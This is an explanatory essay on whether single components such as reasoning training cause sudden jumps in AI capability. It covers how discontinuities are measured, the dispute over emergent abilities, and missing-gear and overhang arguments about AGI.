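# Sudden AI capability gains from single enabling components

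## Capability jumps and the inputs behind them

Some AI systems score far above their predecessors, and people in the field often trace the gain to one new ingredient, such as a training method or a dataset. A well-known case is OpenAI's language model o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, with a single attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 51%. According to *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, o1 most likely took less than 20% more computing power to train than the model it was developed from, so the gain did not come from a much larger training run. OpenAI and Epoch AI both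 credited one new training step, which taught the model to reason at length before answering.

Whether a single component deserves credit for a sudden capability gain depends on three questions. The first is whether there was a jump at all, or only a good result on tests that happened to suit the new model. The second is whether the component caused the jump. For example, o1 also used more computing power on each question than GPT-4o did, so more than one thing had changed. The third is whether knowing the cause helps anyone predict the next gain. A yes to one question does not settle the others, because a real jump may have several causes, and a correctly identified cause may produce no further gains after its first success.

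### What goes into a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Compute is the amount of arithmetic involved, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithms are the procedures, including the function's structure and the rule for adjusting its parameters during training. Data is the material the model learns from, and hardware is the chips that do the arithmetic, usually graphics processing units (GPUs).

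The same chips can supply different amounts of compute, depending on the algorithm they run. The chip company Nvidia used 140,000 hours on its H100 chip for one training stage of its model Llama-Nemotron Ultra. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and large training jobs typically run such chips at 30 to 40% of their peak speed. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* assumes 30% and estimates that the stage used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a developer whose algorithm tolerates the lower precision can get up to twice the compute from the same chips. It is then unclear whether to attribute the gain to the hardware or the algorithm.

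Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* describes pretraining as the stage in which a model learns to predict each next token in a huge and varied body of text, which gives it a broad base of knowledge. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples) and methods that use human ratings to make the model more useful to users. Until about September 2024, developers of most language models used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. The balance has since shifted toward post-training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, though larger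 pretraining runs still help.

The post-training method behind o1 is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and the algorithm changes the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning training rewards correct final answers, so it suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, better than fiction. During training, the model learns to write a long chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning that precedes its answer. OpenAI says o1 learned through this process to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one fails.

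Long reasoning uses compute every time a model answers a question. Researchers call this inference-time or test-time compute to distinguish it from training compute. Epoch AI found that turning on extended reasoning in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiplied the number of tokens it wrote by 10 to 20. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning on each problem, so the headline score depends partly on how much compute OpenAI chose to use for each answer.

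A score can also depend on the software around a model, such as a program that lets the model use tools and work in steps (a scaffold), or code that collects many answers and picks one. On the AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem. It scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a separately trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. A programming contest gives a cleaner comparison. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many candidate programs, used a selection procedure to choose which 50 to submit, and scored 213 points. OpenAI calculates that it would have scored 156 on average if it had submitted candidates at random. The selection procedure therefore contributed more than a quarter of the points.

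### When a gain counts as a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has a definition of a jump that allows comparison across technologies. A discontinuity, in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, is an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past. Its size is the number of years of past progress that the advance delivered at once:

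size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose the best score on a hypothetical test rose from 40 in 2020 to 46 in 2023, or two points a year, and a new system scored 72 in 2024. The 26-point gain would have taken 13 years at the old rate but took one, so the discontinuity is 12 years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out this procedure and classifies discontinuities of more than ten years as "moderate" and those of more than a hundred years as "large".

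Because elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up exactly a century's expected progress in one step has a discontinuity of zero. The size of a discontinuity also depends on the past rate of progress. If scores on the invented test had been rising by six points a year, the same 26-point gain would be a discontinuity of only 3.3 years. Measures of AI performance often rise quickly, so a result that astonishes people who work on AI can be a modest discontinuity when measured in years. The 2007 jump in computer chess, which AI Impacts uses to illustrate its definition, was a discontinuity of a little over five years.

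Measuring a jump also requires choosing a past trend to compare it with, and that choice can matter more than the data. The nineteenth-century steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) of AI Impacts compares it with the growth of British warships and reports that it was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that shoots upward towards a fixed date, and against that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. AI Impacts takes the sensible precaution of calling a discontinuity robust only when it clearly departs from an established trend, but a researcher still has to judge whether it does.

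After a jump of any size, progress may continue at the old rate or a new one. A level shift is a one-off rise after which progress continues at the old rate, while a slope change alters the rate. Suppose another invented score stands at 50 and has been rising by two points a year. A level shift might add ten points at once and leave the rate at two, while a slope change might add nothing immediately but triple the rate to six.

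| Years after the advance | Old trend | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 52 | 62 | 56 |
| 2.5 | 55 | 65 | 65 |
| 5 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

The level shift looks larger for the first two and a half years. After that, the slope change produces the larger total gain for as long as the new rate lasts.

A technology can jump ahead of its trend, change its rate of progress, or do both. After the *Great Eastern* jumped ahead in ship size, it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship, on many measures. The annual gain in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, yet AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds no discontinuity of more than ten years against the linear trend across all records. High-temperature superconductors showed both patterns, as a compound discovered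 in 1987 put the record temperature 140 years ahead of trend and the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. Grace counted 15 trends out of 38 with a relatively sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If this holds generally, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress. However, she calls it a quick observation that needs checking, and the group had picked its trends because they looked likely to contain jumps.

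Nobody can tell on the day of an advance whether it is a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. AI Impacts does not project a faster trend from a single discontinuity and generally waits for a second in a row. People usually make claims about new AI components long before a second discontinuity.

### Enabling components, and what makes one cheap

An enabling component is a single identifiable ingredient (a method, a data source, a hardware feature or a piece of surrounding software) whose addition someone credits with making a capability gain possible. This implies that the gain would not have come without the component, or not at that time and price, which is a stronger claim than that the component helped. It also assumes that one can say where the component begins and ends, which can be hard. For example, several developers of reasoning models fine-tune on worked examples before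 reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI concedes that it is ambiguous how much of this counts as "reasoning training".

Many of the components that attract attention are also thought to cost little compared with the original training run. This may refer to the cost of discovering the component, of applying it once the method is known, or of running the resulting model.

The available estimates mostly cover the cost of applying a technique. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by training an earlier model, V3, with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that this training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million, about 20% of the cost of pretraining V3. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed far less. Its reinforcement learning ran for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem, or about 46,000 attempts. Epoch AI assumes 10,000 tokens per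 attempt, which makes 460 million tokens. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a total of about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, under 0.01% of the pretraining compute. This total leaves out part of the work, some of which OpenAI paid for, because Microsoft had already fine-tuned the model on data from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

The cost of discovery is mostly unknown. Epoch AI found no information on research costs, even from the relatively open developers, and notes that laboratories may have to run many parallel experiments to learn which problems and rewards work. These experiments could cost far more than the final training run. The cost of running a reasoning model is easier to estimate because a model that writes ten times as many tokens per question needs roughly ten times the compute.

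A cheap component may also become expensive to apply. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this kind of reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions. By then OpenAI had trained o3, the successor to o1, with ten times as much compute, though that multiple almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage.

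### Two measures of overall capability

A single exam such as the AIME covers too little to show whether AI capabilities have jumped overall. People debating the pace of progress often cite two broader measures.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's scores on many benchmark tests into one number. In Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5 (90% interval 159 to 166). GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 126. The best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. The small reasoning model o1-mini beat the previous leader by 6.6 points, which is a discontinuity of slightly less than one year at the older rate. On this index, the arrival of reasoning models therefore looks much more like a change in the rate of progress than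 a large jump.

The other measure is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The paper estimated a time horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. By May 2026 the estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take a person eight hours or longer, so there is little data for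 fitting the upper end of the curve. Most of the tasks also come from software and research. For computer use that depends on vision, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

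## When a jump lies in the measure rather than the system

A smooth improvement can look like a jump if the score gives no credit for partial success. Suppose a model must write a five-token answer, which is scored as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Per-token accuracy | Average wrong tokens out of five | Answers accepted |
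|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

Per-token accuracy less than doubles between the first row and the last, but the score rises about 25-fold. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With twenty tokens, the same three models would score roughly 0%, 1% and 36%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo set out this arithmetic in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) and pointed out that small tests make the problem worse. For example, a model with 30% per-token accuracy should get about one five-token answer in 400 right, so a test of 100 questions will usually give a score of zero.

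Long tasks magnify small gains in a similar way. If a model completes each step with probability p and a single error ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive from this the number of steps a model can complete half the time:

steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

A model that is 99% reliable per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% reliability, it has the same chance of completing about 138 steps. On a test of single steps, the improvement is half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise. But it halves the error rate, so the model gets about twice as far before it fails. On a 69-step task, its chance of success rises from 50% to 71%.

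The formula assumes that per-step accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha's group tested the first assumption by giving models a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers and asking them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The models' own earlier mistakes were part of the cause. When the experimenters planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further, though not for models with reasoning training. In a related test, DeepSeek's V3 failed at four steps in one turn, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed over 100. Compounding alone can't explain so large a gap, but the test set-up differed as well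 as the training, because V3 had to answer without a chain of thought.

A model's reliability is also hard to infer from its time horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fits METR's data well. He has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length often cannot show whether it does. If half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10%, nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half. The overall risk then appears to fall with time, even though it is constant within every task.

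### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper collected dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

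A model's failure at a task can look like evidence of a missing component when more scale would be enough. Even the largest GPT-3 model performed at chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test without that change, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scale doesn't explain every gain, however. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Better data and architecture are possible reasons, but nobody ran the ablations to check because they would have cost too much.

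Wei's group had already considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. On six of the tasks they measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the correct answer, and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were flat. They still thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, partly because sudden gains also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

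Schaeffer and his colleagues tested predictions based on this suspicion. They gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. When they scored the answers by the number of tokens that needed correcting, rather than as all-or-nothing, the sudden gains became smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing measure. The group also examined the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the target text. The other gives full marks if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and zero otherwise, so classification tasks have a threshold too. When the group re-scored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct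 answer, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image-recognition models by counting a success only when a model classified several images correctly in a row.

This is strong evidence about the cases they re-scored. It does not rule out real thresholds, and Schaeffer and colleagues say so themselves.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some jumps that remained when the metric changed. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and compared them by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts that text. On two exams, MMLU and a Chinese one, and two sets of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size. On the exams, the probability given to the correct option, a continuous measure, also began to improve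 only around that point. The Brier score was less clear, since it was already falling before the threshold. Performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so these results look more like a slope change than a level shift.

A later rise in scores can be predictable even when small models' scores are flat. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) made tests gradually easier, for example by showing a model part of a worked solution. On the word problems of GSM8K, models scored near zero without help until about 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. One version of the method, which blends in predictions from a stronger model, used models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the 25.9% score of a model with a thousand times more compute. Its forecast was within 3 percentage points of the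 actual score, while an ordinary forecast from the same models missed by 13. The method works within a family of models trained in the same way, so it helps little in forecasting what a new component will do.

### Different results from the same recipe

Most studies of scale train only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition from 200 random seeds at each size. A seed fixes the random parts of training, such as the model's starting parameters. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. A researcher with one run per size could therefore see a steady trend or a sudden breakthrough,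 depending on the seeds.

The split remained under a continuous metric, so this explanation differs from Schaeffer's. Some models really had learned to handle longer numbers and others had not. Models with a single layer never learned to, which suggests a minimum size. To test a larger model, the group scrambled the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different ways and continued training it on text that included some MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU material, some runs scored near zero and others scored 25%, the level of guessing, or better. The runs differed largely in whether the model had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, a much narrower skill than knowing the subjects. Because of the cost, the group did not train large models from scratch many times, so the size of this effect in leading models is uncertain.

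Skills can also appear suddenly during a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten runs at each of five sizes of the language model Pythia. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller models never did, and the skill appeared at different times in different runs. It appeared at the same time as a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Copying the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the change gave that version most of the skill. This is good evidence of a sudden change inside the system, at least for a few simple skills in small models.

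Because results vary between training runs, developers can easily credit a new component with a gain it didn't cause. Suppose a skill appears in 60% of training runs at a given model size, with or without the component. A developer who trains one model without it and one with it has a 24% chance of seeing the first fail and the second succeed. Training several models of each kind would expose the mistake, but few developers can afford to do that at the scale of leading models.

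### Release dates, saturated tests and changed task sets

The public sees a model's abilities when the developer releases it, which may be long after they developed. If a company's best internal score rises by one point a month and it releases a model every January, public scores jump 12 points each year, although nothing sudden has happened. AI Impacts' formula correctly gives no discontinuity here. But if the company holds one model back for eleven months and releases its successor a month after that, 12 points seem to arrive in a month, and the formula gives a discontinuity of eleven months.

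Test scores also have a floor and a ceiling. van Adrichem and colleagues found that accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. On such a curve, five models at equal intervals of ability might score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The third model looks like a breakthrough and the fifth makes progress look stalled, even though each model improves on the previous one by the same amount. Once a test is saturated, with the best models scoring close to the maximum, researchers usually move to a harder one, and progress seems to start again from near zero.

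If a test's tasks change partway through a series of scores, that change may account for part of any jump between the old scores and the new ones. A breakpoint fitted to the combined series could then mark the date the tasks were revised. The same analysis can also give different answers on two versions of a test. When Ruiqi Zhao compared repeated runs on METR's first task set, the results for five leading models were evidence against a risk of failure that stays constant or falls during a task. On the revised set, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

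### Testing a reported jump

The most useful test of a reported jump is whether it still appears with a continuous metric, on a second benchmark and under a fixed test set-up. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends similar checks and adds that a claim is stronger if someone can identify the mechanism inside the model.

A continuous metric could be the probability a model gives to the correct answer, or the share of steps it completes. If the jump disappears under such a metric, the improvement was gradual, though it may still have been large. A second benchmark can show whether the gain is confined to one kind of task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best scores that models reach on six benchmarks with a given amount of pretraining compute, and checked the estimates against later models.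 The estimates held up well on four of the six, but attainable scores in mathematics kept rising. A jump in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of a general one. A fixed set-up means the same questions, prompts, surrounding software and number of attempts, and ideally the same compute for each answer.

OpenAI's o1 passes some of these checks. The AIME gives no credit for partly correct work, which may exaggerate o1's gain there, but the model also improved on science questions. The set-up differed between the models, because o1 used more compute per answer than GPT-4o. A fairer comparison would give GPT-4o a similar amount of compute, for example by taking its most common answer over many attempts. On this evidence the improvement was real, but the AIME scores are a poor guide to how much of it came from the training.

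A threshold that exists only in the measure can still matter a great deal to users. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is useless to the sender, however smoothly the model's per-digit accuracy has improved. Users also need different levels of reliability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the task length that models manage 80% of the time doubles about as fast as the 50% time horizon, but it is four to six times shorter. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026) in which requiring four successes out of four cuts the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4.

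Thresholds also make whichever component arrives last look more important. In the five-token example, an early component that raises per-token accuracy from 50% to 60% lifts the score from 3% to 8%. A later one that raises accuracy from 90% to 95% lifts the score from 59% to 77%. The later component adds half as much per-token accuracy but more than three times as much to the score.

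## The argument that one missing component can hold back everything else

Some researchers think a late component could do more than look important. AI might stay weak at a task, or at intellectual work in general, because it lacks one part, and then improve enormously when somebody supplies it. The argument has four premises:

1. The capability needs several components working together.
2. All but one of them are already in place.
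3. The last one is cheap to add once people know what it is.
4. Nobody adds a weak version of it first.

If all four premises are true, capability jumps when the last component is added. The first two are enough for a large gain. The other two make it sudden, because a component that needed a lot of resources would take years to build up, and a series of weak versions would spread the gain over time.

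### How the weakest component can set the level

Suppose an AI system has three components that score 90, 90 and 10 out of 100, and its capability equals the lowest of the three scores. Its capability is 10. If a developer raises the last component to 90, capability rises to 90, although the other two components have not changed.

The size of the jump depends on how the components combine. Capability might instead be the product of the three scores, treated as fractions, or their average.

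| How components combine | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| Product | 8.1 | 72.9 | 64.8 |
| Sum, divided by three | 63.3 | 90 | 26.7 |

The product and the lowest score both rise ninefold, though the product gains fewer points. The sum rises by only 42%, because the two good components were already contributing to it.

The three rules also differ in how much warning they give. Suppose the first two components had earlier improved from 50 to 90 while the third stayed at 10. The product would have risen from 2.5 to 8.1, and the scaled sum from 36.7 to 63.3. Under the lowest-score rule, capability would have stayed at 10, showing none of that progress. Real AI components probably interact less strictly than the lowest-score rule implies, but they do interact. For example, the advantage of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language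 models, seems to grow with scale.

After the jump, raising the third component from 90 to 100 would not increase capability, because the other two now set the limit. Adding a missing component therefore raises capability once, and further progress depends on the components that were there before. If developers had instead improved the third component by 20 points a year for four years, capability would also have risen quickly, by 20 points a year, but not by 80 points at once.

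Aviation is a real example. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. According to Grace, planes had been improving in both speed and range, but their speed could not count towards this record until they could fly some 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, so if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Instead, another sixteen years of gains in speed counted towards the record all at once, producing a discontinuity of 351 years. Range was the lagging component, but engineers had increased it gradually from a few hundred feet, so it was not an easy last-minute addition.

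### Missing gears, secret sauces and overhangs

People have applied this reasoning mainly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that if programmers took a long time to find one key insight, AI might leap from below human level to far above it once they did.

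Bostrom's scenario does not specify how much of the resulting capability would come from the insight itself. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page that collects arguments on the subject, distinguishes a missing gear from a secret sauce. A missing gear is a small final piece that makes the existing parts work, while a secret sauce is a major conceptual breakthrough that accounts for most of the capability.

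A developer could tell a missing gear from a secret sauce by adding the component to a poor system. Under the lowest-score rule, adding a gear that scores 90 to a system whose other parts score 10 leaves capability at 10. A secret sauce would be more like a component with 80% of the weight in a sum, where the other two have 10% each. Adding it at 90 to the same poor system gives a score of 74. People who expect a missing gear should therefore expect the project with the best existing system to benefit most, whereas a secret sauce could let a small outside group overtake everyone.

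In the "one algorithm" version of the argument, the secret sauce is a single algorithm for intelligence. As AI Impacts sets out the argument, if intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might discover it in a few steps or even one, and each step would bring huge progress. One reason to think it is simple is that evolution discovered human intelligence relatively quickly. Another is the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's finding that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a simple and uniform structure. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* identifies this finding as the origin of the hypothesis that one general learning algorithm does most of the brain's work. The rival view is that the brain is a messy collection of specialised mechanisms, so no single discovery would reproduce it.

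Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might be the one algorithm that was missing. If so, the insight has already been found, and the remaining progress depends on hardware and adjustments.

An overhang is a stock of some input that people cannot use until another component arrives. AI Impacts describes an overhang of compute. Searching for a working AGI design may take far more compute than training one system, and training may take far more than running it. Whoever completes the search would then have enough hardware to train the system quickly and run a vast number of copies. The missing component is the design, and the overhang is the hardware that has a better use once someone finds the design.

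An ordinary component could also lead to a sudden jump if it pushes an AI past a payoff threshold. *Missing gear for intelligence* gives the example of an AI that is useless for AI research at an IQ of 30 but can automate some part of it at 35. The first project to reach 35 could then pull away from its rivals through the research its AI does. *Sudden emergence*, an entry on the same wiki, distinguishes a jump to AGI from an explosion of progress after it, and notes that "hard takeoff" can mean either. The missing-component argument concerns the jump to AGI. An AI that rapidly improves itself could produce the later explosion even if its builders had reached AGI gradually.

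### Yudkowsky's last gear

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has defended both kinds of jump. In 2008 he gave most weight to self-improvement, but he also drew on evolution. By his figure, humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, yet their abilities differ enormously. He thought this was slight evidence for a critical threshold in general intelligence, where adding the last missing component would make a machine far more powerful.

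*Missing gear for intelligence* collects other remarks of his, which point in both directions. He observed that a few simple gears might make up 2% of a machine's mass, yet removing them could cut its performance by much more than 2%. His example was the culture that children absorb from other people, without which they grow up severely limited. But he doubted that this sort of component would take long to redevelop, compared with the deeper secrets of how the brain computes. Elsewhere he wrote that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture mostly a matter of deep insights, which sounds much more like a secret sauce. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he imagined a project turning a seven-day lead into an unbridgeable gap, though a week is a very short lead if the final step requires a great discovery.

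The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker evidence than it appears. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that evolution cannot add a missing gear to an otherwise finished machine, because every ancestor had to survive with the brain it had. Engineers can assemble parts that do nothing until the last one is in place. A jump may therefore be easier in engineering than in evolution, but then the human case is not an example of one. AI Impacts adds that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and humans may not have been disproportionately better at that than earlier hominids. A developer who aimed for human-like abilities might well have produced a chimp-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat worse. Human success may also owe more to language, which lets groups share inventions, than to any change in individual brains.

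The programmer and writer Wei Dai argued that the brain of John von Neumann, one of the twentieth century's greatest mathematicians, must have been built very much like a typical professor's. A comparable gain in AI might therefore take only a few design changes, and a small project could find them first. This supports the claim that small changes to a working design can have large effects. But there are people at every level of ability between the typical professor and von Neumann, which would be surprising if a single component separated them.

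### Byrnes's simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, made a more specific case in 2025. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack, and that their developers make up for the lack with enormous amounts of compute and engineering work. He also believes, though he did not argue for it, that no amount of either will be enough to take language models to superintelligence.

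Byrnes's main evidence for the core is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The cortex consists of roughly 100 million repeating units with about six layers each, and its design has to fit in a rather small genome. Without any redesign, it has allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers do, but they disagree, and nobody has turned one into a simulation with practical uses. He concludes that a very different and much more powerful learning algorithm exists and that AI researchers have yet to find it.

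He also expects it to need very little hardware. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train and run a human-level system, with a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for language models in 2022. If so, the world already has a huge compute overhang. He also predicts a "neuroscience overhang", in which some 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain would help researchers fill in the rest once they understood the main principle. In his argument, then, the secret sauce would make large stocks of other inputs more valuable.

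The cortex shows that a physical system can do what brains do, but it is much less clear that the algorithm is the only thing missing. A human brain needs years of experience before it can do science, and nearly all children get that experience among adults who already have language and knowledge. Byrnes answers that children without a grammatical language can create one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, and that keen learners can teach themselves from a library. The sign language example shows that a group can build part of its own culture. But a library contains the work of many earlier generations, so it is an extra component rather than evidence that the algorithm is enough.

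### Attacks on the premises

Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, disputes the premise that only one component is missing. He thinks most of the value of innovation comes from many small gains rather than a few large ones, and he expects AI to be similar. Suppose a system has 100 components, each working at 99%, and its capability is their product, about 37%. Perfecting all of them would raise capability to 100%, but perfecting any one would add less than half a percentage point, so no single component accounts for the shortfall. AI Impacts makes a related point about the one-algorithm version of the argument, noting that society has invented many simple things before and few of them caused discontinuities. Anyone who thinks intelligence is different needs a reason why it should be unusually simple, even among simple inventions.

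Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the premise that nobody adds a weak version of the missing component first. He expects very powerful AI to precede incredibly powerful AI, probably by years. Most technologies combine many smaller innovations and usually work tolerably with some of those missing. A slightly worse version of a valuable system is then also worth building, and somebody builds it earlier.

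The same reply weakens the argument from compute overhang. AI Impacts points out that a company with a better audio player can copy it to millions of machines at once, but on each machine it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Running vast numbers of AGI copies would cause a jump only if the first AGI were already far better than the software it replaced. Copying software can therefore magnify a discontinuity, but it is hard to see how it could create one. Unused hardware is also less likely to accumulate if hardware brings outsized gains, because developers would already be using as much of it as they could.

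A person can sometimes stand in for the missing component. Drivers already use computers for navigation and do the rest themselves, so AI Impacts expects no jump in navigation when cars become fully autonomous. This works only when people and machines can divide up the task. A human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer that steers badly. Under the lowest-score rule, a computer can replace a driver only once it is good enough at every part of driving, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts, such as noticing bicycles.

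Some components are worthless in a weak version. In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits causes others to split. The reaction dies out if that number averages 0.9, but if it averages 1.1, a single fission leads to nearly 14,000 in the hundredth generation. A researcher who expects a sudden jump in AI capability needs a reason to think that intelligence has a similar threshold. Christiano's reply is persuasive for components that help in proportion to their quality, as most additions to AI systems do, but it doesn't rule out an exception.

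AI Impacts' third reply concerns cost. Suppose guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun that reached 500 would be a hundred times more useful. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much on making one. The new gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so buyers would see no great jump in value for money. In general, a component with a large expected payoff attracts effort early, so it is no longer cheap by the time it works.

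Under this reply, technical measures can still jump, as the speed of guns does in the example, and AI benchmark scores are technical measures like speed. Nuclear weapons appear to fit the pattern, with an enormous jump in explosive power per unit of weight but no clear jump in cost-effectiveness. The reply also depends on people knowing about the benefit in advance, a difficulty that *Missing gear for intelligence* raises as an open question. Manufacturers can aim for 500 metres per second if they know it matters, but they can't fund an idea that nobody has had.

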